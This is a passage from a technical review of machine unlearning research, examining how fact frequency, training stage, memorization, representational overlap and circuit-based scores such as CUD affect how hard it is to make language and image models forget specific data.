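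Their runs on the 15% sets at different learning rates allow a fairer comparison. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, NPO lowered the popular facts to 0.06 and the retain score to 0.22. The rare facts needed a higher rate, $3\times10^{-5}$, to fall to 0.05, and this lowered the retain score to 0.19. So at nearly equal forgetting, the retain score fell about as far for both sets, and if anything slightly less for the popular facts. With gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate, the popular facts fell to 0.50 and the rare ones only to 0.94. These results contradict the paper's statement that popular facts consistently require more aggressive settings.

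Gemma 7B showed the opposite pattern. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to between 0.85 and 0.89, and the score on rare facts from 0.46 to between 0.25 and 0.32. The retain score didn't fall in the runs on popular facts, but it fell by 0.03 to 0.10 in the runs on rare ones. The popular facts may have resisted, or the same settings may have been too weak for them. It is hard to tell how much removing them would have lowered the retain score without stronger runs.

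Page views are also a rough substitute for counts. They measure the popularity of a question's subject, so a question about the capital of France and one about an obscure detail of France get the same score. Before Llama was fine-tuned on all the facts, it scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% and only 0.05 on the least popular 15%. It had learned many of the popular facts in pretraining and almost all of the rare ones in fine-tuning, so the benchmark's comparison of popular and rare facts also compares knowledge from two stages of training.

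### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The training stage at which a model learns a fact could matter as much as how often the fact appears. Deeb and Roger's recovery tests had already suggested that invented birthdays, taught by fine-tuning, were easier to erase than facts from pretraining. The UNLamb team examined the question with a second benchmark, DUAL. In *Anatomy of Unlearning* (February 2026), Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues reported 10–50% higher retention when a fine-tuning step came before unlearning. Fine-tuning only adds to what the model has read, so a theory based only on total exposure would not predict this improvement.

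In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that accepts images and text. They fine-tuned it on 100 fictional people, then made it unlearn 50 of them. In a separate experiment, they made it unlearn 20 real celebrities it had already learned about. Accuracy on the forget set fell in both cases. On MMBench, a test of general ability with images, the model lost at most about 10% of its original score after unlearning the fictional people and more than 90% after unlearning the celebrities.

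That comparison varies the number of people as well as the stage of training. The researchers also chose celebrities the model could already answer questions about, and these people have many more connections to other facts the model has learned. The team mentions using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust a frozen model, only for the experiments on fine-tuned knowledge. If the celebrity runs changed all of the model's weights, they could have done more damage for that reason alone. The choice of weights did matter in another of the team's comparisons. Gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated the language model together with the layer that connects it to the image encoder, and to 48.8 when it updated only the language model.

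*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026) offers a closer comparison. Chew, Lu and colleagues paired real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the invented items to two image-and-text models by fine-tuning. They then applied NPO with the same settings to both kinds of knowledge. Performance on the fine-tuned items collapsed within the first pass over the forget data, while performance on the pretrained ones declined much more slowly. The gap was in the same direction but smaller when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some methods barely worked and others ruined the model. The study tracks forgetting by number of passes, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of knowledge would compare at equal damage.

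Chew and colleagues approach the question of damage with a proof. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the score on the target knowledge has to fall, and $K$ the most that this score can change per unit of distance moved in weight space. The weights then have to move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. The team assumes that moving a distance $d$ in any direction lowers the retained score by at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$. In this expression, $\mu$ sets how quickly the damage grows, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small step could improve retained knowledge. Together these give

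$$\text{retention cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive as long as $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$. Fine-tuned knowledge, by contrast, has a solution with no cost at all: go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning.

The proof assumes most of what it sets out to show. The team uses the damage term to represent how pretrained knowledge is entangled with everything else, and they apply it only to the pretrained case. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and describe the result as conditional. The other half of the proof shows that a clean solution exists for fine-tuned knowledge, but an unlearning algorithm that doesn't have the earlier weights still has to find it. Restoring those weights would also erase everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, and the proof doesn't count that loss because it measures retention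 against the original model. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof is that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove.

Like a count, training stage appears to be a property of the data that a developer could look up in a training log without examining the model. But in these studies, fine-tuned facts are usually also invented, recently learned, stated in only a few texts, and connected to little else. Recency alone can't explain why such facts are easy to remove, because in Yu and colleagues' experiments the material that came last was usually the slowest to forget.

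How the developer fine-tunes the model may matter as well. Chew and colleagues used low-rank adapters both to teach the invented facts and to unlearn them, and one small update may be easy to cancel with another. They caution that changing all the weights might give different results. Unlearning could then differ between two models that had learned the same facts from the same texts. So the training stage at which a model learns a fact, though part of its training history, probably affects unlearning through how the weights change. To isolate the effect of stage, researchers could teach a model the same invented facts in the same wording and the same number of times, either mixed into pretraining or added at the end.

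### What a stronger belief would mean

Krishnan and colleagues explain the frequency effect in terms of "belief", a term they take from earlier work on editing models. On this account, repetition changes a state of the trained model, and that state affects unlearning. Their experiments varied the repetition and measured what survived unlearning, but didn't measure the state itself. Accuracy on both groups of biographies was similar before unlearning, so any difference in belief must have been one that accuracy doesn't capture.

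A strong belief could mean a confident one. Suppose the answer is a single word with probability $p$, and let $z$ be the raw score that the model gives this word before it converts scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down $\log p$, and the strength of its push on $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p$$

This is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999, so unlearning would start much more slowly on the fact with the higher $p$ even if the model stored both facts in the same way. Optimizers that rescale their updates would offset some of this difference, particularly if the model were equally confident about the whole forget set. A slow start also doesn't explain the biography results very well, because accuracy on the questions fell at a similar pace for both groups and the gap appeared only in the completions.

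Confidence could still explain that gap in another way. Suppose that before unlearning, the model gives the right employer a probability of 0.99 for a high-count person and 0.6 for a low-count person, so it completes both biographies correctly. If unlearning on the questions then incidentally damages both completions equally, the low-count answer may become less likely than a competing answer while the high-count answer remains the most likely.

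A strong belief could also mean that the model has several ways of producing the fact. Unlearning on questions might disable one of these pathways but leave others that can still complete a biography. Borisiuk and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, writing that popular facts resist unlearning because pretraining encodes them redundantly. But they tested only the models' outputs and didn't look for redundant pathways inside the models.

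Both interpretations predict that common facts will survive unlearning better, so the frequency experiments can't distinguish between them. A first step would be to record the probability the model assigns to each person's employer before unlearning, then compare common and rare facts with equal probabilities. If the gap in survival disappeared, repetition would be protecting facts by making the model more confident in them, and an auditor could measure that confidence without access to the training data. If the gap remained, the auditor would need to look for the difference in the model's circuits or in the gradients that unlearning uses.

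## Memorization and overlap with data that must be kept

The number of times a fact appeared in training doesn't show how much the model depended on any one appearance. A classifier can label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly even if that photograph was missing from its training data, because thousands of others resemble it. If someone labeled a cat "truck" by mistake, the classifier can reproduce that label only by memorizing the photograph. Vitaly Feldman defined a score for this difference, and in 2020 he and Chiyuan Zhang computed it for standard image collections. For an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

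$$\text{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $A$ is the training algorithm and $f$ is a model that it produces. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights, so each term is a probability over many training runs. With invented figures, the two photographs might score as follows:

- Ordinary cat: $0.99-0.96=0.03$
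- Cat labeled "truck": $0.95-0.02=0.93$

The score measures the effect of leaving out one example at a time, so it can be low for a fact that many examples repeat. If ten biographies state a person's employer, a model trained without one of them can still learn the employer from the other nine, so each biography scores close to zero. If only one biography states the employer, it scores close to 1. By this measure the rare fact is more memorized, although leaving out all ten biographies together would give the common fact a high score too. A fact can therefore be hard to erase even when erasing the influence of one document that states it is trivial.

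### Memorized images

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested whether memorized examples are harder to unlearn. They worked with image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They scored all 45,000 training photographs and built three forget sets of 3,000 each, from the lowest scores, the scores nearest 0.5 and the highest scores. After running each unlearning algorithm, they compared the result with a retrained reference. Let $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ be the absolute differences in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. Their "tug-of-war" score is

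$$\text{ToW}=(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t)$$

so a model that matches the reference on all three scores 1. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. NegGrad+ is the image-classifier counterpart of GradDiff. Random relabeling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to that set.

| Method | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
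|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Random relabeling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning gets harder as memorization rises, except with the two relabeling methods. But the first row of the table complicates this conclusion. The unmodified model scores 0.99 on the least memorized photographs, because the retrained reference also classifies nearly all of them correctly. The unmodified model scores 0.23 on the most memorized ones, which implies that the reference got only about a quarter of them right. The algorithms therefore had a much larger gap to close on the highly memorized set, and they closed more of it. Fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap between the unmodified model's score and a perfect score on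 that set, compared with a little over half on the medium set. Accuracy on the forget set also fell most for the highly memorized photographs. These photographs were "harder" in the sense that the unlearned model ended up further from its target, even though it had changed more.

The same reasoning explains the exceptions. Relabeling forces the model to give wrong answers. This brings it closer to the reference on highly memorized photographs, which the reference mostly gets wrong, and moves it further away on the others. The researchers used this in a second experiment, unlearning 1,000 photographs at each of three levels of memorization. Fine-tuning scored 0.85 when all 3,000 were unlearned at once and 0.71 when random thirds were unlearned in sequence. Splitting the photographs by memorization raised the score to 0.94. The best result, 0.97, came from leaving the least memorized photographs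 alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized.

How a score treats excessive forgetting can also change the ranking. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) used a version of the tug-of-war score without the absolute values, so a model scores higher when it forgets more than the reference does. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, SalUn's score fell from 95% on the least memorized set to 45% on the most memorized, the reverse of its trend on CIFAR-10. This score does not penalize SalUn for misclassifying ordinary photographs that the reference classifies correctly. The dataset and network also differed, so the scoring may not fully explain the reversal.

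The choice of optimizer can also change which examples are harder to unlearn. On CIFAR-100, Tang and Khanna ran SCRUB, which trains the model to agree with its original outputs on retained images and disagree with them on the forget set. It scored 13% on the least memorized photographs and 58% on the most memorized. With an optimizer designed to find flatter regions of the loss, the scores became 98% and 50%. The first result alone would suggest that memorization makes unlearning easier, but the highly memorized photographs scored lowest in most of their other comparisons.

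### Overlap in the model's representations

The second factor Zhao and colleagues studied is overlap between the forget set and the retain set. Just before its final layer, a classifier represents each photograph as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Photographs that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. If the two sets occupy the same region, the researchers expected that erasing one would also damage the other. They write $\phi_i$ for the embedding of photograph $i$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ for the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ for the average over all the training data. The entanglement score is

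$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own average, and the denominator measures how far apart the averages are. If each set has a spread of 10 and each average lies at a squared distance of 2 from the overall average, the score is $20/2=10$. If that squared distance falls to 0.2, the score rises to 100.

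The team built forget sets with different entanglement scores by sorting the photographs by their distance from the average. On CIFAR-10, the 3,000 most distant photographs scored about 310, and sets from further down the list scored 1,077 and 1,612. Every algorithm did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, in all four combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, the tug-of-war score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 for fine-tuning, from 0.94 to 0.80 for NegGrad+ and from 0.77 to 0.44 for random relabeling.

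But the score for doing nothing also fell, from 0.94 to 0.76. Memorization also differed across the three sets, averaging 0.08 in the least entangled set and 0.39 in the most entangled, so it could account for some of the apparent effect of entanglement. Entanglement can't explain the memorization results in the same way, because the most memorized of the three earlier sets had the lowest entanglement score. The least memorized of them had an entanglement score of about 21,000, more than ten times that of the set built to be highly entangled, yet it needed almost no unlearning.

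These scores are large partly because of how the formula works. If a forget set contains photographs from all ten classes in the usual proportions, its average embedding will be close to the overall average. The denominator is then close to zero and the score is very large, whether or not its photographs have close neighbors in the retain set. In *Position*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) similarly object that averaging embeddings may not capture how the two sets overlap.

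The damage also doesn't always happen the way Zhao and colleagues suggest, with the relabeling of one photograph pulling its retained neighbors toward the same wrong label. On the most entangled CIFAR-10 set, SalUn kept 99.97% accuracy on the retain set. It scored poorly because its accuracy on the forget set fell to 41%, compared with 77% for the retrained reference. Random relabeling lowered retained accuracy to 92%, but excessive forgetting accounted for more of its poor score.

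Rizwan and colleagues found no clear relationship between overlap and difficulty when they unlearned one image at a time. They estimated how densely the remaining training data surrounded each image, then ran four unlearning algorithms on classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They measured success by combining the change in the model's prediction for the removed image with the change in its performance on test images. They did not compare the result with a model retrained without the image, so the algorithms had to make the model misclassify even images that a retrained model would get right. Removing a single image may also disturb its neighbors too little for their density to matter, whereas removing 3,000 related images could disturb many.

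Whether entanglement and memorization count as data-side or model-side factors depends on what the experimenter changed. Zhao and colleagues kept the original model fixed and changed which photographs it had to forget, so their study can count as data-side. But they chose the photographs by their embeddings, and a different network could embed the same photographs differently and give them different entanglement scores. Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement in the model while keeping the data fixed. The memorization score depends on the training algorithm as well as the data, because its definition includes the algorithm.

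### When unusual examples are easier to forget

Overlap and memorization affect unlearning differently in language models. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German. They added ordinary sentence pairs and random ten-character strings to its training data, in groups of 512 examples that appeared once, 10 times or 100 times. They then unlearned one group at a time by gradient ascent, with no retain term.

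After one pass over the forget set, the model still assigned noticeably higher probability to the random strings than to strings it had never read, but its translations were nearly as good as before. The ordinary sentences lost all the probability they had gained from training, and translation quality dropped. The random strings were therefore harder to unlearn if difficulty is measured by the number of steps, but easier if it is measured by damage to what the model should keep.

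The researchers traced the damage to overlap between the unlearned text and the rest of the training data. When they unlearned ordinary sentences, other similar sentences in the training data also became less likely, though the algorithm did not target them. Similar sentences from outside the training data hardly changed. A random string has little similar text in the training data, so unlearning it affects little else. This supports the idea that overlap makes unlearning more damaging, without relying on Zhao's score.

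Baluta and colleagues also compared memorization with what they call difficulty, but they use that word for how surprising an example is to a reference model that never saw it. It doesn't measure how hard the example is to unlearn. They found a weak correlation between the two for sentences the model had read once and a strong one after 100 readings. Much of that pattern follows from the definitions. Ignoring averages over training runs, memorization is

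$$m(x)=\log f(x;\theta_0)-\log f(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text. Difficulty is the second term, $-\log f(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})$. After 100 readings the trained model gives the text a probability close to 1, so the first term is close to zero and the two measures are almost equal. After one reading the two models still give similar probabilities, so memorization is small whatever the difficulty.

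Repetition increases memorization here because the reference model was trained on none of the copies, whereas extra copies would reduce it under the score that leaves out one example at a time. When unlearned, the more surprising sentences had slightly better trade-offs between forgetting and translation quality. This doesn't fit the paper's statement elsewhere that unlearning more memorized or more difficult examples does more damage.

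Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, offer a theory of why unusual examples might be easier to forget. They start from a model that has fitted all its training data, so the gradient of every example's loss is zero. Let $w$ be a small displacement of the weights from that point, and let $H_i$ be a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on example $i$ curves in each direction. After the displacement, the gradient of that loss is approximately $H_iw$. An unlearning step lowers the loss on retained examples and raises it on the forget set:

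$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\bar H_r w_k-\alpha\,\bar H_f w_k\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha$ sets the weight on forgetting, and $\bar H_r$ and $\bar H_f$ are averages over small random batches of retain and forget examples. The retain term pulls the weights back to where they started, and the forget term pushes them away. If the displacement shrinks over many steps, the model returns to its original state and unlearning has failed. If it keeps growing, the model leaves that state, which Chang and Khanna count as success.

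The outcome depends partly on coherence, the degree to which different examples curve the loss in the same directions. When coherence is high, the retain set pulls the weights back along the same directions in which the forget set pushes them, so the two effects largely cancel. When it is low, the forget set can push the weights in directions where the retained examples barely pull them back. The team proves that the model will leave its original state once the curvature of a suitable average over pairs of retain and forget examples passes a threshold proportional to coherence. A more coherent dataset therefore needs sharper curvature before the model can escape.

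To connect coherence with memorization, they imagine that each example combines a signal shared across the dataset with its own random noise. If the signal is weak, the network can fit the training data only by memorizing the noise. Random noise vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the memorized examples curve the loss in different directions, which makes coherence low and forgetting easier. If the signal is strong, the model uses it to fit all the examples and resists forgetting them.

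The mathematical support for this last step is weaker than the verbal argument. Chang and Khanna derive upper bounds for two quantities and compare the ratio of the bounds under very weak and very strong signals. The ratio is at most twice as large when the signal is very strong. Upper bounds also don't show which actual value is larger, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but doesn't prove it.

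Their experiments generally agree with the prediction. They trained a small network on 50 artificial examples, unlearned half of them, and found that the loss on this forget set rose most where the network had memorized noise. They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise added to the images. After 450 steps of unlearning, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 2.3, so only the noisiest condition stands out. However, the loss on the forget set would also rise if unlearning had damaged the whole model.

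Chang and Khanna's finding that memorized examples are easier to forget can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that they are harder, because the studies measure difficulty differently. Suppose a retrained model would have a loss of 0.1 on an ordinary photograph and 4 on a mislabeled one, and unlearning raises the losses from near zero to 0.1 and 2. The mislabeled photograph's loss has risen about twenty times as much but is only halfway to its target. Chang and Khanna would call that photograph easier to forget because its loss rises faster, while Zhao and colleagues would call it harder because the unlearned model ends up further from the retrained one.

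The studies also define memorization differently and use different models. Zhao's team compared photographs within one model, whereas Chang and Khanna's CIFAR-10 test compared models trained on cleaner and noisier versions of the data. Chang and Khanna's theory covers the fitting of unusual details, and they leave verbatim memorization in language models to future work. None of these studies tested everyday facts in a general-purpose language model. If the theory carries over, an obscure person's employer should behave like the noise and a capital more like the shared signal, which agrees with the results of Krishnan and colleagues. Unlearning would still have to lower the probability of the employer more than that of the capital, because a model that had never read about the person would have almost no chance of naming the employer.

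Researchers can also look for difficult forget sets without first deciding what makes them difficult. *Challenging Forgets* (2024), by Fan, Liu, Hero and Liu, does this with two nested optimization problems, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. The inner problem unlearns a candidate forget set by fine-tuning, and the outer one searches for the candidates on which this works worst. The resulting "worst-case" sets are useful for testing algorithms, since a random forget set may contain mostly easy examples. But this search doesn't reveal why a set is hard, and the difficulty could come from the data, the model or the fine-tuning procedure. Cheng and colleagues also use worst-case selection when they build CUD.

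### Answers that the remaining data supplies

A retrained reference can still answer some questions about the forget set. In Zhao's experiments on three CIFAR-10 forget sets chosen for their entanglement, the retrained references correctly classified 95%, 94% and 77% of the photographs, although they had not been trained on any of them. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 84%, 78% and 70%.

The retained text may imply a fact that the model is supposed to forget. Suppose a model has to forget that Ana is Clara's grandmother but may keep the facts that Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father. It could still deduce the first fact from the other two. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) is about facts that a model can deduce in this way. To prevent the deduction, an engineer would have to remove one of the two facts she meant to keep. If the forgotten fact can be deduced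 from the retained text in several independent ways, she has to block each of them, and more of the knowledge she meant to keep is lost.

Exact wording can survive for a similar reason. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, addresses this possibility. For example, a model might complete a standard legal notice word for word because it has read many slightly different versions. The notice's extraction strength would then be high even if developers had removed the exact document and retrained the model from scratch.

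The retrained reference separates these cases from failed erasure. Let $a_u$ be how often the unlearned model gives the right answer and $a_{\text{ref}}$ how often the reference does. Then

$$a_u = a_{\text{ref}} + (a_u-a_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the accuracy that the remaining data and ordinary guessing can supply, and the second estimates what unlearning failed to remove. Suppose a model still names a capital 60% of the time and an obscure person's employer 20% of the time, while the references score 55% and 0%. Only 5 points of the capital's score count as failed unlearning, compared with 20 points for the employer, even though the capital looks three times as resistant from the model's scores alone. The second term is only an estimate, because an unlearned model could match the reference's accuracy by using a leftover trace of the fact instead of inferring it.

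If $a_{\text{ref}}$ is high, the remaining data is the cause, and a better unlearning algorithm could not lower the score without making the model worse than the reference. Stopping the model from giving the answer requires enlarging the forget set or blocking the answer another way. This is true whichever circuit the model uses to produce the fact.

Redundancy of this kind can't explain the frequency effect in Krishnan and colleagues' randomly generated biographies, but it could explain part of the difference between common and rare facts in OLMo-7B. Nobody has retrained OLMo with every statement of a given capital removed, so it's unknown how much of that fact's resistance to unlearning comes from the remaining text. Researchers could estimate this by removing all direct statements of some common and some rare facts from a corpus, training smaller models on what remains, and checking how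 often those models still get the facts right.

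## Scores computed from the model's internals

An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data can't count how often a fact appeared in training, or retrain the model without it. Two teams have proposed scores that estimate a fact's resistance to unlearning from the trained model. CUD, from Cheng and colleagues, compares the circuit behind a fact with the circuits behind other facts that proved easy or hard to unlearn. MRD (Memory Removal Difficulty) measures how much the probability of a text changes when researchers add small random changes to the weights. Each team reports that its score predicts resistance, but the two scores hardly agree when applied to the same facts.

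### Finding a circuit

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so each component has a direct connection, or edge, to every later one. A circuit keeps only the edges that matter for a particular answer.

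To find out which edges matter, researchers replace activations, the numbers that components pass along. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researchers run it on a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", and save one component's output. Then they run the first prompt again with the saved output in place of the original and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls. If $M$ is that probability, $x_{\text{clean}}$ the first prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ the saved value of activation $a$, the effect is

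$$M(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}})-M(x_{\text{clean}})$$

When no suitable second prompt exists, they can set the activation to zero.

Testing every edge this way would take a separate run for each. Cheng and colleagues' TOFU experiments used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and the edge numbers in their results run past 383,000. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects from a single gradient. For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$,

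$$\text{EAP}(e)=\Delta a_u\cdot\frac{\partial M(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial a_v}$$

where $\Delta a_u$ is the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly $M$ responds to a small change at $v$.

This shortcut works badly when the model is very confident. Suppose $M$ is a logistic function of one activation, which equals 6 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. Replacing it lowers $M$ from 0.998 to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so EAP predicts a fall of only 0.02. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $K$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_K$, spaced evenly between the first prompt and the second:

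$$\text{EAP-IG}(e)\approx\frac{\Delta a_u}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial M(x_k)}{\partial a_v}$$

The method blends the lists of numbers that represent words, because words themselves can't be blended. With five blended inputs, its estimate in this example is 0.89. Unlearning studies need this correction because models often give memorized answers a probability close to 1, where a single gradient could miss much of the circuit.

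Replacing one activation at a time can also miss backup pathways. If either of two edges is enough to produce "Paris", replacing one of them changes almost nothing. EAP-IG gradually changes the whole prompt, which weakens both edges together, so it is more likely to detect them. Its result is still an estimate, so researchers have to remove the edges to confirm it.

### How CUD scores a fact

The fullest account of CUD comes from Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding Unlearning Difficulty*, a later version of the paper that introduced the score. They begin by searching TOFU's default forget set of 400 question-answer pairs for the facts that are easiest and hardest to unlearn. The search adapts the worst-case method that the previous section described. Each fact $z_i$ has a switch $w_i$, which is 1 if the fact is in the candidate set and 0 otherwise. An inner step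 unlearns the candidates with a loss like GradDiff's, which gives new weights $\theta_u(w)$. An outer step then looks for the hard candidates, whose loss stays low even after unlearning:

$$\min_w\;\sum_i w_i\,L\big(z_i;\theta_u(w)\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

For the easy candidates, the team maximizes the same expression, because a high loss after unlearning means the model has forgotten the answer. They repeat the procedure with five random seeds and keep only the facts that appear in all five results.

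As printed, these formulas don't determine how many facts to choose. In the hard search, choosing no facts gives the smallest possible value. In the easy search, the $\lambda$ term rewards a larger selection, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as favoring a small one. Their code presumably limits the size in some other way, but they don't report how many facts they selected.

Next, they extract a circuit for each of the two groups from the model before unlearning. These are the reference circuits, $\mathcal{C}_E$ for easy and $\mathcal{C}_H$ for hard. Each circuit is then represented as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each edge it contains. The list doesn't record how strong the edges' effects are.

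To score a new fact, the team extracts its circuit and measures its similarity to the easy reference, $s_E$, and to the hard reference, $s_H$. The main results use cosine similarity. If two circuits have 1,000 edges each and share 800 of them, their similarity is 0.8. The score is

$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

A fact with $s_E=0.8$ and $s_H=0.6$ has a CUD score of $0.2/(0.2+0.4)=0.33$, which marks it as fairly easy to unlearn. A fact with $s_E=0.5$ and $s_H=0.9$ scores $0.5/(0.5+0.1)=0.83$, which marks it as hard.

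The score depends only on the relative distance to the two references. A fact with similarities of 0.98 and 0.96, whose circuit closely matches both references, also scores 0.33. So does a fact with similarities of 0.55 and 0.10, whose circuit doesn't match either very well. An auditor would probably trust the two ratings to different degrees, but she can't distinguish them by their CUD scores.

CUD can rate a new fact before anyone unlearns it, as Cheng and colleagues emphasize, but building its reference circuits requires retain data and repeated unlearning runs on other facts. This took about an hour for TOFU's default forget set and 104 minutes for a set twice as large. The auditor can therefore work without the original corpus but needs some examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep.

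### Results on easy and hard sets

The table adds results for each method to the averages given earlier for the easy and hard forget sets, which the team picked from TOFU with CUD. It also includes the default forget set, which the team unlearned with the same settings. Unlearning efficacy is 100 minus the score on the forget set. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

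| Method | Default set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

With all four methods, the model forgot at least ten points less on the hard set than on the default set. Results on the easy set were much closer to the default, and with UNDIAL the model forgot only 0.3 points more. On this evidence, CUD is better at finding hard facts than easy ones. Cheng and colleagues report that the default set covers the whole range of CUD scores, so the easy and hard sets might have been expected to differ from it by similar amounts.

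The paper mentions five methods but leaves RMU out of its results. RMU would have been an informative test because it acts directly on the model's internal activations rather than on its outputs.

The table also doesn't give each set's score before unlearning. Cheng and colleagues report one efficacy score from before unlearning, 22.0. If every set started there, unlearning added 21.7 points on the hard set and 35.8 on the default set. But if the model had learned the hard facts better and the hard set started at 10, its score rose by 33.7 points, almost as much as the default set's. Facts whose loss stays low after unlearning may well have had an unusually low loss before it.

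The hard set still scored below the default set when the team used two other measures of similarity, by 12.8 and 10.6 points, compared with 14.1 for cosine. The team also recomputed CUD using UNDIAL's loss instead of GradDiff's to choose the reference facts, and the two versions of the score had a correlation of 0.76. The team describes this as robustness, but it also means that a fact's rating depends partly on the algorithm that selected the references.

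In a second experiment, language models trained on the MovieLens ratings to recommend films had to forget links between particular users and films. With GPT-2, average efficacy was 76.6 on a default set, 56.2 on the hard set and 83.5 on the easy one. The retain score was 53.3 after unlearning the hard set and 80.9 after unlearning the easy one, a gap as large as the one in efficacy. Results with a Llama 3 model were similar. However, some films have far more ratings than others, so popularity could have contributed to these differences.

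TOFU better rules out differences in exposure as the explanation. The authors in its dataset are invented, so the model didn't encounter them in pretraining. Each author has 20 question-answer pairs, and the model is trained on every pair equally often in fine-tuning. If only exposure mattered, CUD's easy and hard sets would be equally hard to unlearn. The 17-point gap between them is the best evidence from this work that facts seen equally often can differ in how strongly they resist unlearning.

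Although the model saw each question-answer pair equally often, it may have seen some facts more often than others. For example, several of an author's answers may mention the same genre, while only one gives the birthplace. In the team's word counts, "genre" appears 45 times among the hard facts and 28 times among the easy ones. That may be a coincidence, but repetition of facts across questions could explain part of the gap.

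### Early and late connections

Cheng and colleagues also looked at which edges appeared more often in one group's circuits than in the other's. The table lists some of their examples, with the share of each group's circuits that contain each edge. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, and "output" is the final step that scores each possible next word.

| Edge | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
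| Input to MLP 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| MLP 2 to MLP 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| MLP 5 to MLP 7 | 66.6% | 48.0% |
| MLP 6 to MLP 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| MLP 9 to output | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| MLP 10 to output | 37.3% | 45.3% |

The edges more common among easy facts lie in the early and middle layers, while those more common among hard facts mostly lie in later layers, including two that lead directly to the output. The team cites this pattern as evidence that hard facts rely on longer paths than easy ones.

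The paper labels these edges "unique" to one group, but every one of them appears in both groups, and the groups differ only in how often. Circuits for hard facts also contain some of the early edges more often than the late ones. For example, 48% of these circuits contain the edge from MLP 5 to MLP 7, compared with 36% for the edge from MLP 9 to the output.

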